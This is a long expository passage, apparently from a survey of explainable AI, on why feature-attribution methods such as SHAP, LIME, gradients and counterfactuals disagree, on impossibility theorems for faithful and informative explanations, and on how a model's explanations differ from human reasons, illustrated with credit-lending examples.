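Two methods can disagree even about a function as simple as 10*a* + *b*. At *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 5, the gradient is 10 for *a* and 1 for *b*, so the gradient method ranks *a* first. Gradient times input is 1 for *a* and 5 for *b*, so that method ranks *b* first. Both rankings are correct, because a small change in *a* would move the output more than the same change in *b*, while *b* contributes more to the current total.

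The results from Krishna and colleagues fit this account well. The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients. Methods from different pairs consistently disagreed more. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad both measure sensitivity, whereas the other two multiply a gradient by the size of the feature or its distance from a reference. Agreement is therefore weak evidence of correctness, since two methods may agree because they do nearly the same calculation.

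Sarpong and Commey propose checking four things before declaring a conflict:

1. Both methods must explain the same output and use the same features. A method that explains the probability of default is not comparable with one that explains the yes/no decision, and a method that treats "region" as one feature is not comparable with one that treats each region separately.
2. The value functions and references must match. Comparing interventional SHAP with conditional SHAP would fail this check.
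3. The analyst should measure each method's approximation error by running it again with many more samples or steps. LIME and general-purpose SHAP both rely on random samples, and two runs of the same method can differ.
4. Only if the explanations still differ should the analyst report a real disagreement.

These checks matter even for one method. In *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) studied a network that detects floods in satellite radar images. They explained its predictions by covering part of an image and recording how the predicted probability of water changed. They varied the size and shape of the covered patches and what replaced them, such as the lowest value in the image, a patch from elsewhere or a shuffled version of the same pixels. Changing these settings alone could produce contradictory explanations. Replacement values are a particular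 problem in radar images because they can have a physical meaning. For example, calm water usually looks dark on radar, so a dark patch meant to remove information may look like a flood.

When two explanations are both correct, someone still has to choose between them, and that person may have an interest in the result. *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* (2024) compared about 92,000 counterfactuals from different methods and found high levels of disagreement. When several were available, a malicious user could pick one that mentioned a chosen feature or one that left it out. Each counterfactual may be true, in that the stated change would reverse the decision, so a lender could avoid mentioning an awkward feature without giving a false explanation.

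Scoring competing explanations for faithfulness does not reliably identify the best one, because the scores can disagree too. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* found this when it applied the available scores to local explanations of tabular data. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Tomsett and colleagues in which a method that came first on one score often came last on another.

Better measurement may not resolve these disagreements. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that the criteria define different quantities, so their results would differ even without measurement error. One criterion might test whether removing the highlighted features lowers the model's score, and another whether the model's internal computation uses them. Krishna and colleagues suggest that practitioners first decide what the explanation is for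 and then choose the method that best serves that goal. This seems right, but practitioners would need to state a more exact goal than "explain the prediction".

Some researchers see disagreement as useful. *XALIGN* (2026) presents a visual tool for comparing explanations and treats their differences as a source of insight into the model. The position paper *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) partly agrees, but adds that if methods measure different things, a test with one method can't show that a model's explanations are stable in general. It compares a general claim of stability to reporting statistical significance without naming the test. Among the image networks it studied, DenseNet201's stability varied by only 1.3% across methods, while InceptionV3's degraded by 17.3%.

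### Regions where explanations agree

Two methods can use the same output, reference and value function and still treat interactions differently. For low income in the both-needed lending model, some methods report the feature's effect on its own, which is 0.25. Others report its effect once everything else is known, which is 0.5. SHAP reports the average of the two, 0.375.

In *GRANITE*, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) trace disagreement between attribution methods to such interactions and to correlated features, which methods handle differently depending on their value function. They propose dividing the data into regions where both matter little. The algorithm tries many splits, keeps the one that most reduces the disagreement between two chosen methods, and repeats the process within each part, much like growing a decision tree.

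Splitting the lending model's applicants once, by debt, is enough to make the three ways of counting agree. Among applicants with high debt, the score depends only on income and averages 0.5, so low income adds 0.5 under all three. Among applicants with little debt, income adds nothing under any of them.

The split also reveals a difference between the models that ordinary SHAP averaged away. Both models had the same ordinary SHAP explanation for the refused applicant, but among high-debt applicants, low income adds 0.375 in the additive model and 0.5 in the both-needed model. The drawback is that the regional number compares the applicant only with other people who have high debt, so high debt itself gets no credit. A reader therefore needs to see the region along with the number.

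Herbinger and colleagues tested the method on models that predict hourly bike rentals from ten time and weather features. The algorithm often split on whether it was a working day, which makes sense because rentals peak at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days. The table shows how much disagreement remained for a boosted-tree model, on data the researchers had not used to find the regions.

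| Source of disagreement | One level of splits | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions | 30% | 12% | 4% |
| Correlated features | 36% | 16% | 11% |

Three levels of splits can produce up to eight regions, which is still manageable. The method works best when effects change abruptly, as they do between working days and weekends. If the effect of one feature changes smoothly with another, the method may need too many regions to read easily. The experiments dealt with interactions and correlation separately, and removing both at once could take many more splits.

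### Equally good models with different explanations

All of this concerns one model. But a dataset rarely determines a single best model. The *Rashomon set* is the set of different models that predict about equally well on the same data. In symbols, it contains every model M for which

L(M) ≤ L(M*) + ε

where L is the model's average error, M* is the best model available, and ε is a small amount of extra error that the analyst is willing to accept. The name comes from a 1950 film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same event.

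Features A and B are again two credit bureaus' records of the same missed payment. Each real applicant gets the same score from every model in the table below, which shows the models' interventional SHAP values for someone with a missed payment.

| Score | SHAP value of A | SHAP value of B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5A + 0.5B | 0.25 | 0.25 |

No test on real applicants could justify preferring one of these models, yet one explanation credits the first bureau's record, another credits the second's, and the third splits the credit equally. Conditional SHAP would assign 0.25 to each record for all three models, which removes the conflict in this case but hides which records each model uses. Correlated features are rarely exact copies, and *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) reports that conditional SHAP doesn't solve the problem when the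 features have equal causal effects.

### Why no ranking can have all three properties

Caraker and colleagues prove that a ranking of features can't always be faithful, stable and complete at once. They define the terms as follows:

- A ranking is *faithful* to a model if it places one feature above another whenever the model gives that feature a larger attribution.
- A ranking is *stable* if it stays the same whichever of the good models one explains.
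- A ranking is *complete* if it puts every pair of features in order, without ties.

The proof starts with two good models, one that gives income a larger attribution than debt ratio and one that does the reverse. A complete ranking must put one feature first, say income. A stable ranking must then put income first for both models. But a faithful ranking must put debt ratio first for the model that relies more on it, which is a contradiction. The proof was also verified with Lean, a program that checks mathematics.

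Training can easily produce such a pair of models. In boosted trees, for example, when two features are strongly correlated, the *random seed* (the number that sets the random steps in training) may affect which one the first tree splits on. That feature then supplies most of the information the two share. Later trees correct the remaining errors, so the other feature has less to contribute.

Under idealised assumptions, the feature with the early advantage gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many splits as the other, where ρ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, that is about 5.3 times as many. The ratio in the paper's simulations at that correlation was only 1.3 to 2.5, depending on tree depth, so the formula overstates the effect considerably. Random forests are less prone to this effect because they train each tree independently, so the early advantages tend to cancel out.

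The theorem applies only when two acceptable models rank a pair of features in opposite orders. Correlation between the features makes this likely but doesn't guarantee it. If debt ratio carries much more information than income, for example, every good model may rank it first. The paper's description of the ranking as a coin flip applies to interchangeable features, and real features are seldom exactly interchangeable.

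Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable attributions after retraining in 68% of them. They think the true rate is higher, because their survey had limited power to detect instability. They also describe a credit model that uses annual income and debt-to-income ratio, whose correlation is typically about 0.7 to 0.85 in absolute value. Over 20 rounds of training with different seeds, SHAP can rank income first about half the time and the ratio first the other half, so whether a refusal letter named income as the main reason would depend on the seed.

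### Averaging and reporting ties

Since no ranking can have all three properties, Caraker and colleagues give up completeness. They train about 25 models with different seeds and average each feature's attributions. To compare two features, they divide the average difference between their attributions by its standard error (the standard deviation of the difference across models, divided by the square root of the number of models). If the result is below 1.96, they report a tie, because the difference is too small to distinguish from random variation.

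In a test on artificial data with groups of correlated features, two separately trained models ranked a pair of correlated features in opposite orders 16% to 19% of the time. Averaging over 25 models reduced this to 3% to 4%. Resampling the data used to calculate SHAP for a single model made no difference, because the variation came from training.

Twenty-five models will not always be enough. To keep the chance of ordering a pair wrongly at 5% or less, the number of models must be at least

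2.71 × σ² / Δ²

where Δ is the true average difference between the two attributions and σ is its standard deviation across models. In a well-known breast-cancer dataset, the least stable pair was two closely related measures of size, perimeter and area. Their difference was about 0.15 standard deviations, so the formula gives 2.71 / 0.15², or about 120 models. With 25 models the pair still changed order 29.8% of the time. The paper's summary promises a rate below 1% with 25 or more models, which these results do not support as a general rule. For two interchangeable features Δ is zero, and no number of models would produce a meaningful order. A tie is then the correct answer.

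### From overall rankings to single predictions

Caraker and colleagues rank features by average importance over a whole dataset, so their rankings are global. The proof also covers local attributions, since it still holds if the two models disagree about one applicant. But the 68% figure and the results for 25 models do not apply to local rankings, which can be more or less stable than global ones.

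Consider two linear models that score risk from income and debt, with both measured as the number of standard deviations by which the applicant is worse than average. One model gives income a weight of 0.6 and debt a weight of 0.4, and the other reverses the weights. If the two features have similar distributions, the global rankings are opposite. Multiplying each weight by the applicant's distance from the average gives the local interventional SHAP values:

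| Applicant | Income weighted 0.6 | Income weighted 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Income 1 worse, debt 1 worse | Income 0.6, debt 0.4 | Income 0.4, debt 0.6 |
| Income 2 worse, debt 1 worse | Income 1.2, debt 0.4 | Income 0.8, debt 0.6 |

The models disagree about the first applicant but agree that income matters more for the second, whose income is unusually low. Models can also agree on the overall ranking but disagree about an individual applicant. Suppose the weights on income and debt are 0.6 and 0.4 in one model, and 0.55 and 0.45 in another. Both models rank income first overall. But for an applicant who is 1 unit worse on income and 1.4 units worse on debt, the contributions of income and debt are 0.6 and 0.56 in the first model, and 0.55 and 0.63 in the second, so the first ranks income higher and the second ranks debt higher. A bank that has checked its global ranking therefore still doesn't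 know whether a particular customer's explanation is stable.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared local SHAP values between pairs of models that made the same predictions, with 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets. In 35.4% of them, the two explanations had a rank correlation below 0.5, the study's threshold for substantial disagreement. In one illustration, two models rate the same defendant as high risk, but XGBoost gives the most weight to prior convictions (38%), while logistic regression gives the most to age (42%).

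According to the study, the type of model is the main cause of disagreement. Models of the same type mostly agreed, whereas tree-based models agreed much less with linear ones. Interactions between features explain why. Suppose an outcome depends on education multiplied by experience. A tree model can represent this, so the credit it gives to education depends on the person's experience. A linear model gives education the same weight for everyone and may also spread some of the credit over other correlated features. More data won't remove the difference, because a linear model still can't represent the interaction.

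The 35.4% figure needs some care because the study counts models as equivalent when their final yes/no predictions match. Two models that gave an applicant risks of 0.55 and 0.95 would be equivalent at a cutoff of 0.5, and some difference in their explanations would be natural. Rank correlation can also understate the change that a customer would notice most. If two explanations list the same ten features in the same order except that the top two are swapped, their rank correlation is 1 − 6 × 2 / (10 × 99), or about 0.99, so they would count as almost identical even though the main reason had changed.

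This helps reconcile the study with the finding that retraining the same type of model can change the top feature. Thackshanaramana reports a perfect correlation between models of the same type, but only after removing the training variation that Caraker and colleagues were studying. Thackshanaramana also argues that the SHAP values of tree models with equal predictions will converge as the data grow. The two credit bureaus are a counterexample for interventional SHAP. A tree that uses only A and a tree that uses only B will agree on every applicant, however many there are, but their explanations will never converge.

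### Whether each explanation is true of its own model

One could object that the instability comes from training, not from the explanations. If one model relies on income and another on debt, a faithful method should give them different attributions. Caraker and colleagues largely agree, and say their result is not a criticism of SHAP, which correctly computes each model's Shapley values.

The objection is right when the question is about the model a bank uses. Suppose that model reads only bureau A's record, and an applicant discovers that the missed payment never happened. Getting bureau B to correct its record would not change the score, and an explanation of the bank's model correctly gives B a value of 0. An average over equally good models would give A and B 0.25 each and might send the applicant to the wrong bureau. Caraker and colleagues recommend averages for learning what a type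 of model tends to rely on. For debugging a model in use, they advise reporting that model's own SHAP values with a warning about instability.

The objection is much weaker when people use an explanation to support a claim about more than one model. If the bank told its board that bureau A's record predicts default better than bureau B's, it would be wrong, because the two are identical. If the bank retrained its model, two customers with the same finances who applied a month apart could receive different main reasons for refusal, although nothing about lending had changed. A bank could also train several equally accurate models and keep the one with the most convenient explanations, and every attribution it gave out would still be true of the model in use.

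Even an applicant who asks only about the bank's model may draw too strong a conclusion. If told that income was the main reason, they may assume that the refusal depended on income in particular, when an equally accurate model would have refused them mainly because of debt. The bank can prevent this by reporting its own model's attribution and adding that other equally accurate models rank debt above income.

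## How much a local explanation can reveal about a complex model

Any explanation a bank gives of a model with several hundred trees has to leave out most of the model. Rudin wrote in a 2019 journal article that "explanations must be wrong." If an explanation matched the model on every input, the bank could use it instead and would never have needed the black box. Any other explanation is wrong for some inputs. Her example is an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time. A reader who cannot tell which tenth of cases it gets wrong has little reason to trust it in any particular case.

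The dilemma applies to explanations that imitate the model, as LIME's weighted sum does near one input. Rudin has this kind in mind when describing an explanation as a separate model that is supposed to replicate most of what the black box does. Other explanations don't imitate the model. Software can calculate the SHAP values of a tree model exactly, and the statement "an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan" is either true or false. Such explanations can be short and entirely correct. The dilemma doesn't settle how much a reader can conclude about other predictions from a correct statement about one.

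### What the reader can rule out

In a paper they revised in November 2026, Günther and colleagues conjecture that a model can have useful local explanations for every input only if it is already simple. They make "useful" precise by following a reader through three stages.

1. The reader starts with a class F of all the functions that the model could be. The class represents background knowledge, so a reader who knows only that the bank uses a decision tree starts with all decision trees.
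2. The reader learns the prediction for one input and discards every function that gives a different prediction there. The remaining functions form the set F_predict.
3. The reader sees the explanation and discards every function for which it would be incorrect. The remaining functions form the set F_explain.

An explanation is *non-trivial* if the third stage removes at least one function. To be *informative*, it has to do more. Draw a random sample S of other inputs, and list every combination of predictions that the remaining functions could produce on it. The explanation is informative if some combination that was possible before the explanation may become impossible after it:

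Pr[ F_explain on S ⊊ F_predict on S ] > 0

The symbol ⊊ means that the first set of combinations is a proper subset of the second. A method is informative for a class if this holds for every function in the class and almost every input, once the sample is large enough. It is fully uninformative if this almost never holds, however large the sample.

The lending example with two yes/no features illustrates the definition. The refused applicant knows their own score, 1, but not the score *b* for low income only, *c* for high debt only, or *d* for neither problem. Both SHAP values are 0.375. The difference between them is (*b* − *c*)/2, so *b* must equal *c*. Their sum, 0.75, is the applicant's score minus the average score, so the average is 0.25 and *d* must equal −2*b*. The explanation is informative because the applicant can now rule out a model in which *b* is 0 and *c* is 1, which the prediction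 alone allowed. But *b*, the score after paying off the debt, could still be almost anything, which is why two very different models fitted the same explanation earlier. Günther and colleagues therefore treat informativeness as a minimum requirement, not as proof that an explanation is helpful.

Some explanations fail even this requirement. One that only repeats the prediction is perfectly faithful but trivial. The gradient of a decision tree also fails, though less obviously. A tree's output changes only at its splits, so the gradient is zero for almost every applicant. A zero gradient excludes only trees with a split exactly at the applicant's values, and moving such a split very slightly gives a tree with a zero gradient and the same predictions on the sample. The gradient is therefore non-trivial but not informative.

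### A straight line and a slightly wiggly one

Take a model that scores risk from debt alone, with debt on a scale from 0 to 1. An applicant with a debt of 0.5 scores 0.6, and the gradient there is 0.4. If the reader knows that the model is a straight line, these numbers determine it completely:

0.6 + 0.4 × (debt − 0.5)

The prediction alone would have allowed many slopes, so the gradient is very informative. Now let the model depart from a straight line by up to 0.02, which would hardly matter to a lender. The following function is then possible too:

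0.6 − 0.4 × (debt − 0.5) + 0.01 × sin(80 × (debt − 0.5))

The last term never exceeds 0.01, but it oscillates so quickly that its gradient at 0.5 is 0.01 × 80 = 0.8. Adding this to the trend of −0.4 gives a gradient of 0.4, the same as before.

| | Straight model | Wiggly model |
|---|---|---|
| Score at debt 0 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| Score at debt 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Score at debt 1 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Gradient at debt 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

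The prediction and the explanation are identical, but the overall trends are opposite.

Günther and colleagues prove the general result in a similar way. They take any function that fits the prediction and any finite sample of other inputs, then bend the function inside a region around the applicant that is too small to contain any of the sample. This can produce whatever gradient the reader saw without changing any prediction on the sample, so the gradient doesn't rule out any of the predictions such a function could make for those inputs.

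The argument depends on measuring the gradient at a single point. Comparing the wiggly model's scores at debts of 0.4 and 0.6 gives an average slope of about −0.3, which has the right sign. LIME can also average out small wiggles if the altered copies it uses are far enough from the original.

### Restrictions that make explanations informative

Each of the other common methods is also uninformative for some very flexible class of functions, and most become informative once the class is restricted.

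| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions, even with a limit on the gradient's size; all polynomials | Functions whose gradient is limited in size and changes slowly; polynomials of limited degree with limited coefficients |
| Interventional SHAP | Trees of unlimited depth; sums of one-feature trees of unlimited depth | Trees of limited depth |
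| Anchor with precision below 1 | Trees of unlimited depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision of exactly 1 | | Trees of any depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the closest | Trees of unlimited depth; continuous functions | Trees of limited depth; functions with a limited rate of change, if the reader also learns the counterfactual's score |
| Closest counterfactual | | Trees of any depth; continuous functions |

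For gradients, limiting the size is not enough because a gradient of modest size can reverse within a short distance. In the wiggly model, the gradient of the last term changes from 0.8 to −0.8 when debt changes by 0.04. If the reader knows that the gradient changes slowly, its value at one point restricts the scores nearby.

SHAP uses more of the model than a gradient does, so its failure is more surprising. The values for an applicant depend on the model's overall average and on its outputs for people who match the applicant exactly on at least one feature. A deep enough tree can give each person in a sample their own tiny leaf, with any prediction, without changing those outputs or the average, so the SHAP values don't constrain the sample's predictions. But a tree of depth K has at most 2^K leaves. If the sample is larger than that, the tree can't give each person a separate leaf, and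 fixing the SHAP values rules out some predictions.

The proof assumes that features vary continuously, so two applicants almost never have exactly the same income. Credit data also contain yes/no answers and counts, where many applicants have the same value. The theorem doesn't cover these features, which is why the SHAP values in the two-feature example could be informative without any limit on the model.

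The result for sums of one-feature trees is important because SHAP works best on additive models. In these models, the SHAP value for income is exactly what income contributes to the score, minus its average contribution. But it gives the contribution only at the applicant's own income. If the contribution can jump up and down without limit as income changes, it could be quite different at an income £1 higher.

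A counterfactual reveals more when it is guaranteed to be the closest one. If £45,000 is the closest income that would have secured the loan, and no smaller combination of changes would have worked, the applicant knows that £44,000 would have failed. Without the guarantee, the applicant knows only the decision at £45,000, and £46,000 might be refused. The search procedures used in practice usually find a close counterfactual without proving that it is the closest. A perfect anchor also gives the model's decision for a whole region, but an anchor with a precision of 0.95 doesn't show where the exceptions are.

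Collecting more explanations does not solve the problem. Günther and colleagues extend every negative result in the table to any finite number of explanations (for anchors, only if their regions don't overlap). A flexible enough function can satisfy each explanation by changing within a small region, and still take any values on a finite sample elsewhere. So if the model could be any tree, a developer with 10,000 SHAP explanations could not rule out any pattern of predictions with certainty.

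### Which way to move a feature

Many users have a narrower question, such as whether raising their income would raise or lower their score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, examined whether an attribution can answer it. Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

- A method is *complete* if the attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over the reference.
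- A method is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would give it.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. If a model has only one feature, and an applicant scores 0.6 when the average is 0.4, completeness requires that feature's attribution to be 0.2. This is true whether the score is rising or falling at the applicant's value, so the attribution doesn't show which.

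The theorem treats the user as choosing between two possible behaviours near the applicant, such as "rising" and "falling". Specificity is the probability of accepting the first when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of detecting the second when it is true. Both refer to the least favourable model with the behaviour in question. For any rule that uses only the attribution,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

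A coin toss already achieves 0.5 + 0.5, so the attribution offers no guaranteed improvement over guessing.

The proof needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary around the applicant's value, and part of the reference must lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. Second, the possible models must include ones that follow any given behaviour inside the neighbourhood and continue outside it in straight-line pieces. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second assumption. Bilodeau and colleagues fix the behaviour near the applicant, then adjust the pieces outside until the average produces the attribution they want, which shows that any attribution is compatible with any local behaviour.

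Bilodeau and colleagues cite a published study of eligibility rules for cancer trials in which researchers took a rule's near-zero Shapley value to mean that the rule had no effect on the measured survival outcome. That conclusion requires further assumptions, because a Shapley value is an average in which positive and negative effects can cancel.

The plain gradient does better on this question because it correctly shows the effect of a small enough change. This doesn't contradict Günther and colleagues, because in an unrestricted class such a change may be too small to reach any other applicant.

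A proof about the worst-case model may not apply to ordinary ones, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They used five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets, and trained ten networks on each. For 20 test examples per dataset, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. They then tested whether attributions could predict if raising the feature would raise the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature.

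SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. The networks were small but trained in the ordinary way, so the failure isn't confined to functions built to be misleading.

The first test relies on a misreading, since a large SHAP value does not mean that raising the feature would raise the output. The experiments are strong evidence against using SHAP as advice on what to change, but they provide less evidence about using it to divide an existing prediction among the features.

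*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that standard attributions can fail even on very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It also proves a positive result for methods that credit groups of features instead of single ones.

The more direct solution is to run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse a test for whether the output reacts to a feature, assuming a known limit L on how fast the output can change. The test tries *n* random values within a distance δ and looks for a change larger than ε. It never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

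1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give a sensitivity of 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. Checking ten features together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, takes roughly 20,000 runs to reach a sensitivity above 90%. For a question about one feature, a few well-chosen runs can be more useful than a full list of SHAP values.

### Longer explanations and smaller errors

A bank could also try to give a longer explanation that follows the model more closely. Rao (2025) studies the trade-off between an explanation's length and its error in *The Limits of AI Explainability*. Like Rudin, Rao defines an explanation as a function *g* that approximates the model *f*. Rao measures the complexity of a function by its Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that calculates the function.

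Rao's first theorem is that *f* and *g* differ on at least one input if K(*g*) < K(*f*) − c, where c is a constant that depends on the programming language. If they agreed on every input, the shortest program for *g* would also compute *f*, so the shortest program for *f* could not be longer.

This is the exact version of Rudin's dilemma, with a qualification. The relevant length is that of the shortest possible program that produces the model's results, not the size of the file on the bank's computer. A five-line rule might produce the same results as several hundred trees, in which case the rule would be a short, perfect explanation of the model.

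A second theorem shows that the largest error of any shorter explanation is at least the smallest amount by which a wrong output can differ from the correct one. For a yes/no decision, this means the explanation gives the wrong answer for at least one input. But if a risk score can take any value, a wrong score can be arbitrarily close to the correct one, so the theorem sets no minimum above zero.

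Rao then considers functions whose output changes by at most L per unit of distance. To keep the error within δ, one can divide the input space into small cells and list one value for each. With *d* features, the number of cells grows in proportion to (L/δ)^*d*. At ten divisions per feature, two features require 100 values and ten require 10 billion. A list of this length is enough to approximate any such function, but many can be described with far fewer numbers. A weighted sum of ten features, for example, requires only ten weights and a constant.

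Functions without any pattern are the hardest to explain. Rao argues that for a random yes/no function, any explanation even slightly shorter than the full table of outputs is almost certain to be wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. The counting in the proof supports this only for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length. A model that predicts well on new data has learned some pattern, so this result doesn't describe a typical credit model.

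Rao reports a much more favourable result for local explanations, whose required length grows only with the logarithm of Lr/δ, where r is the radius of the neighbourhood. The proof works when the neighbourhood is so small that the output cannot change by more than δ within it. But the explanation is then just the prediction itself, which Günther and colleagues would call trivial. For larger neighbourhoods, the proof again divides the area into cells and leaves out the space needed to store their values. It therefore doesn't show that a short explanation can accurately describe a wider area.

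Program length is also an imperfect measure of how easy something is to understand. A few lines of code can generate numbers that look random, and someone who has read the code may still be unable to guess the next number without running it.

### How far the proofs reach

The negative results formally don't apply to the trees banks use, because these have limited depth. But the proof that SHAP is informative for such trees relies on samples larger than the number of leaves. For an ensemble of 300 trees, each six splits deep, an equivalent single tree might need a depth of 1,800, with up to 2^1,800 leaves, a number with 542 digits. The ensemble's SHAP values are informative by definition, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could notice the difference on a realistic number of applicants.

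Background knowledge helps more than finite size. A developer who has tested a model, plotted its outputs and limited its depth can rule out many conceivable trees. A customer usually knows none of this, and Günther and colleagues stress that a restriction helps only if the person receiving the explanation knows about it. For instance, a bank could build its model so that less debt never raises the risk score, and tell its customers so. A customer who then hears that a debt of £5,000 would have secured the loan can conclude that £4,000 would have too, other things being equal.

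The framework also requires certainty, a standard so demanding that even a large test of a model's accuracy reveals nothing about new cases, because a flexible enough function could be right on every test case and wrong everywhere else. Developers rely on such tests anyway, since a random sample makes such a failure very unlikely. Many explanations together might likewise support conclusions with high probability, a question Günther and colleagues leave to future research. They also say that explanations remain useful for exploring data and debugging, where a mistaken conclusion does little harm.

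*The Explainability Trilemma*, an essay on what Rao's first theorem means for certifying AI systems, points out another limit of the theorem, which is that the unavoidable disagreement may lie among inputs that never occur. An explanation of a model that reads retinal scans could be correct for every real eye and fail only on physically impossible measurements. A new group of patients or a new scanner could change the inputs and remove this protection. The same point weakens Rao's conclusion that no regulation can combine unrestricted capability, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error. A regulator could reasonably ask for a small error on the cases that arise in practice, and the theorem doesn't rule that out.

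An explanation can also help with a decision without revealing much about the model. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two experiments in which people made judgements with an AI's help. All three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions when they were trying to spot fake hotel reviews. In the other experiment, where people judged whether a text was positive or negative, the explanations contained little that people couldn't work out for themselves, and did not help. The explanations of the hotel reviews helped by adding information about the review being judged, which need not show how the model would treat other reviews.

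### Explanations as idealisations

Some philosophers reply to Rudin that many scientific explanations are also wrong in places. The ideal gas law falsely assumes that molecules have no effect on one another, but students who learn it still come to understand how pressure, volume and temperature are related. LIME arguably simplifies a neural network for similar reasons. A weighted sum is easy to follow, and a weight of zero marks a feature as unimportant in this case, even if it has a slight effect. LIME's focus on small changes to the input also draws attention to the changes an applicant is most likely to make. Sullivan (2024) likewise notes in *SIDEs* that science has not historically demanded strict fidelity to the truth, and that deliberate distortions are common in it.

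The argument that some inaccuracies are harmless is a good answer to the claim that an explanation is worthless because it must be wrong somewhere. It doesn't answer Günther or Bilodeau and their colleagues, whose theorems apply even to perfectly calculated explanations, where the problem is missing information rather than inaccuracy.

Physicists know the conditions under which the gas law is accurate, and have checked it against many measurements. Many explanations of models lack this support. LIME, for example, gives the recipient a formula fitted around one input, often with no indication of how far from that input it still holds. Sullivan accepts that distortion can be legitimate, but finds that leading feature-importance and counterfactual methods fail as idealisations, and suggests ways to repair them.

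Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, makes a more limited case that covers scientific models researchers can inspect and excludes secret commercial systems. Oh argues that approximate explanations can contribute to knowledge if researchers state their limits and test the hypotheses they suggest. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) describes two usual grounds for drawing conclusions about the world from a model: the model predicts reliably, and the explanation is faithful to it. Testing is essential because both can hold without settling whether the conclusions are true, as they do for the credit model that reads only one of two identical records of a missed payment.

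A biologist who gets a list of promising genes from SHAP can test them in the laboratory, and loses some time if the list is wrong. If a bank uses a local explanation to advise a refused loan applicant, the applicant may spend a year paying off the wrong debt and find out only on applying again. Defending local explanations as idealisations therefore works much better for the biologist than for the applicant, unless the bank first checks its advice by running the model on the changed application.

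## Why a model's explanation differs from a person's reasons

When a bank tells an applicant that their debts were too high, the applicant may imagine that somebody looked at the debts and judged them excessive. Loan officers sometimes decide that way. A model that adds up the outputs of several hundred decision trees does not, and even a correct explanation of its score does not describe reasons like a loan officer's.

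### What people do when they explain a decision

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences on how people explain things to one another. Miller complains that most research on explainable AI relied instead on the researchers' own intuitions about what makes an explanation good.

People usually explain why one thing happened instead of another. Miller calls the event that happened the *fact* and the alternative the *foil*. Suppose someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a poor one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain opening the door and turning on the air conditioning equally well.

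People often leave the foil unspoken, and listeners are good at inferring it. "Why did you refuse me?" might mean "when I expected a loan", "when you lent to my colleague" or "when you lent to me last year". A loan officer would work out which one the applicant meant, or ask. SHAP's foil is always the reference, which a developer picked before the applicant asked.

People also select one or two causes from a great many, and the alternative they have in mind helps them choose. Miller's example is an imaginary program that sorts pictures of spiders and insects. Pointing out that the animal has eight legs instead of six is enough to explain why the program labelled a picture "spider" and not "beetle". A full account would also have to cover eyes, wings and stingers. Statistics make weaker explanations than causes do. A loan applicant who hears that "people like you default more often" will probably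 want to know why they do.

Finally, people fit an explanation to what the listener already believes, and they answer follow-up questions. In a dialogue Miller invented, the user asks how the program knows that the animal in a picture has eight legs, and the program highlights them. The user asks how it knows that spiders have eight legs, and it cites its training examples. When the user asks why it didn't answer "octopus", it replies that its only function is to classify arthropods. A list of feature attributions would contain none of these answers.

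Miller distinguishes explanation from *causal attribution*, which is identifying the causes of an event. Showing someone those causes is not enough to explain the event to them. Miller adds that much of explainable AI deals with attribution, which is often the easiest part because the causes inside a program are accessible.

### Causes and reasons

A cause is anything that helped to produce a decision, while a reason is a consideration the person based the decision on and can be asked to defend. Miller takes this distinction from the psychologist Malle, who found that people explain intentional acts mainly by beliefs, desires and values, but unintentional behaviour by causes alone. For example, we ask for someone's reasons for choosing a book, but not for tripping over.

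An intentional act has causes as well as reasons. A loan officer might refuse an applicant because the applicant's debts came to more than half their income, and also because the officer trained at an unusually cautious branch. The officer would offer only the debts as a reason, and only the debts give the applicant something to dispute.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Miller also cites, points out that "why" can mean either "how come?" or "what for?". Planets are round because of physics, while ball bearings are round because their designers wanted them to be. Both questions apply to a credit model. The bank built it for a purpose, but if one of its trees splits applicants at an income of £31,400, that number came from the training data and nobody chose it for a reason. Most questions about a single prediction are "how come?" questions.

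People readily see reasons where there are none. In a 1944 experiment, Heider and Simmel showed participants a film of two triangles and a circle moving around a screen. The participants described the shapes as having intentions, emotions and personalities. If people see intentions in triangles, they will probably also see reasons in a bank model's decision when it comes with a fluent explanation.

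### The argument in three premises

The case for treating the two kinds of explanation differently can be set out as follows:

1. A person's explanation of a decision states reasons that others can question and hold the person to.
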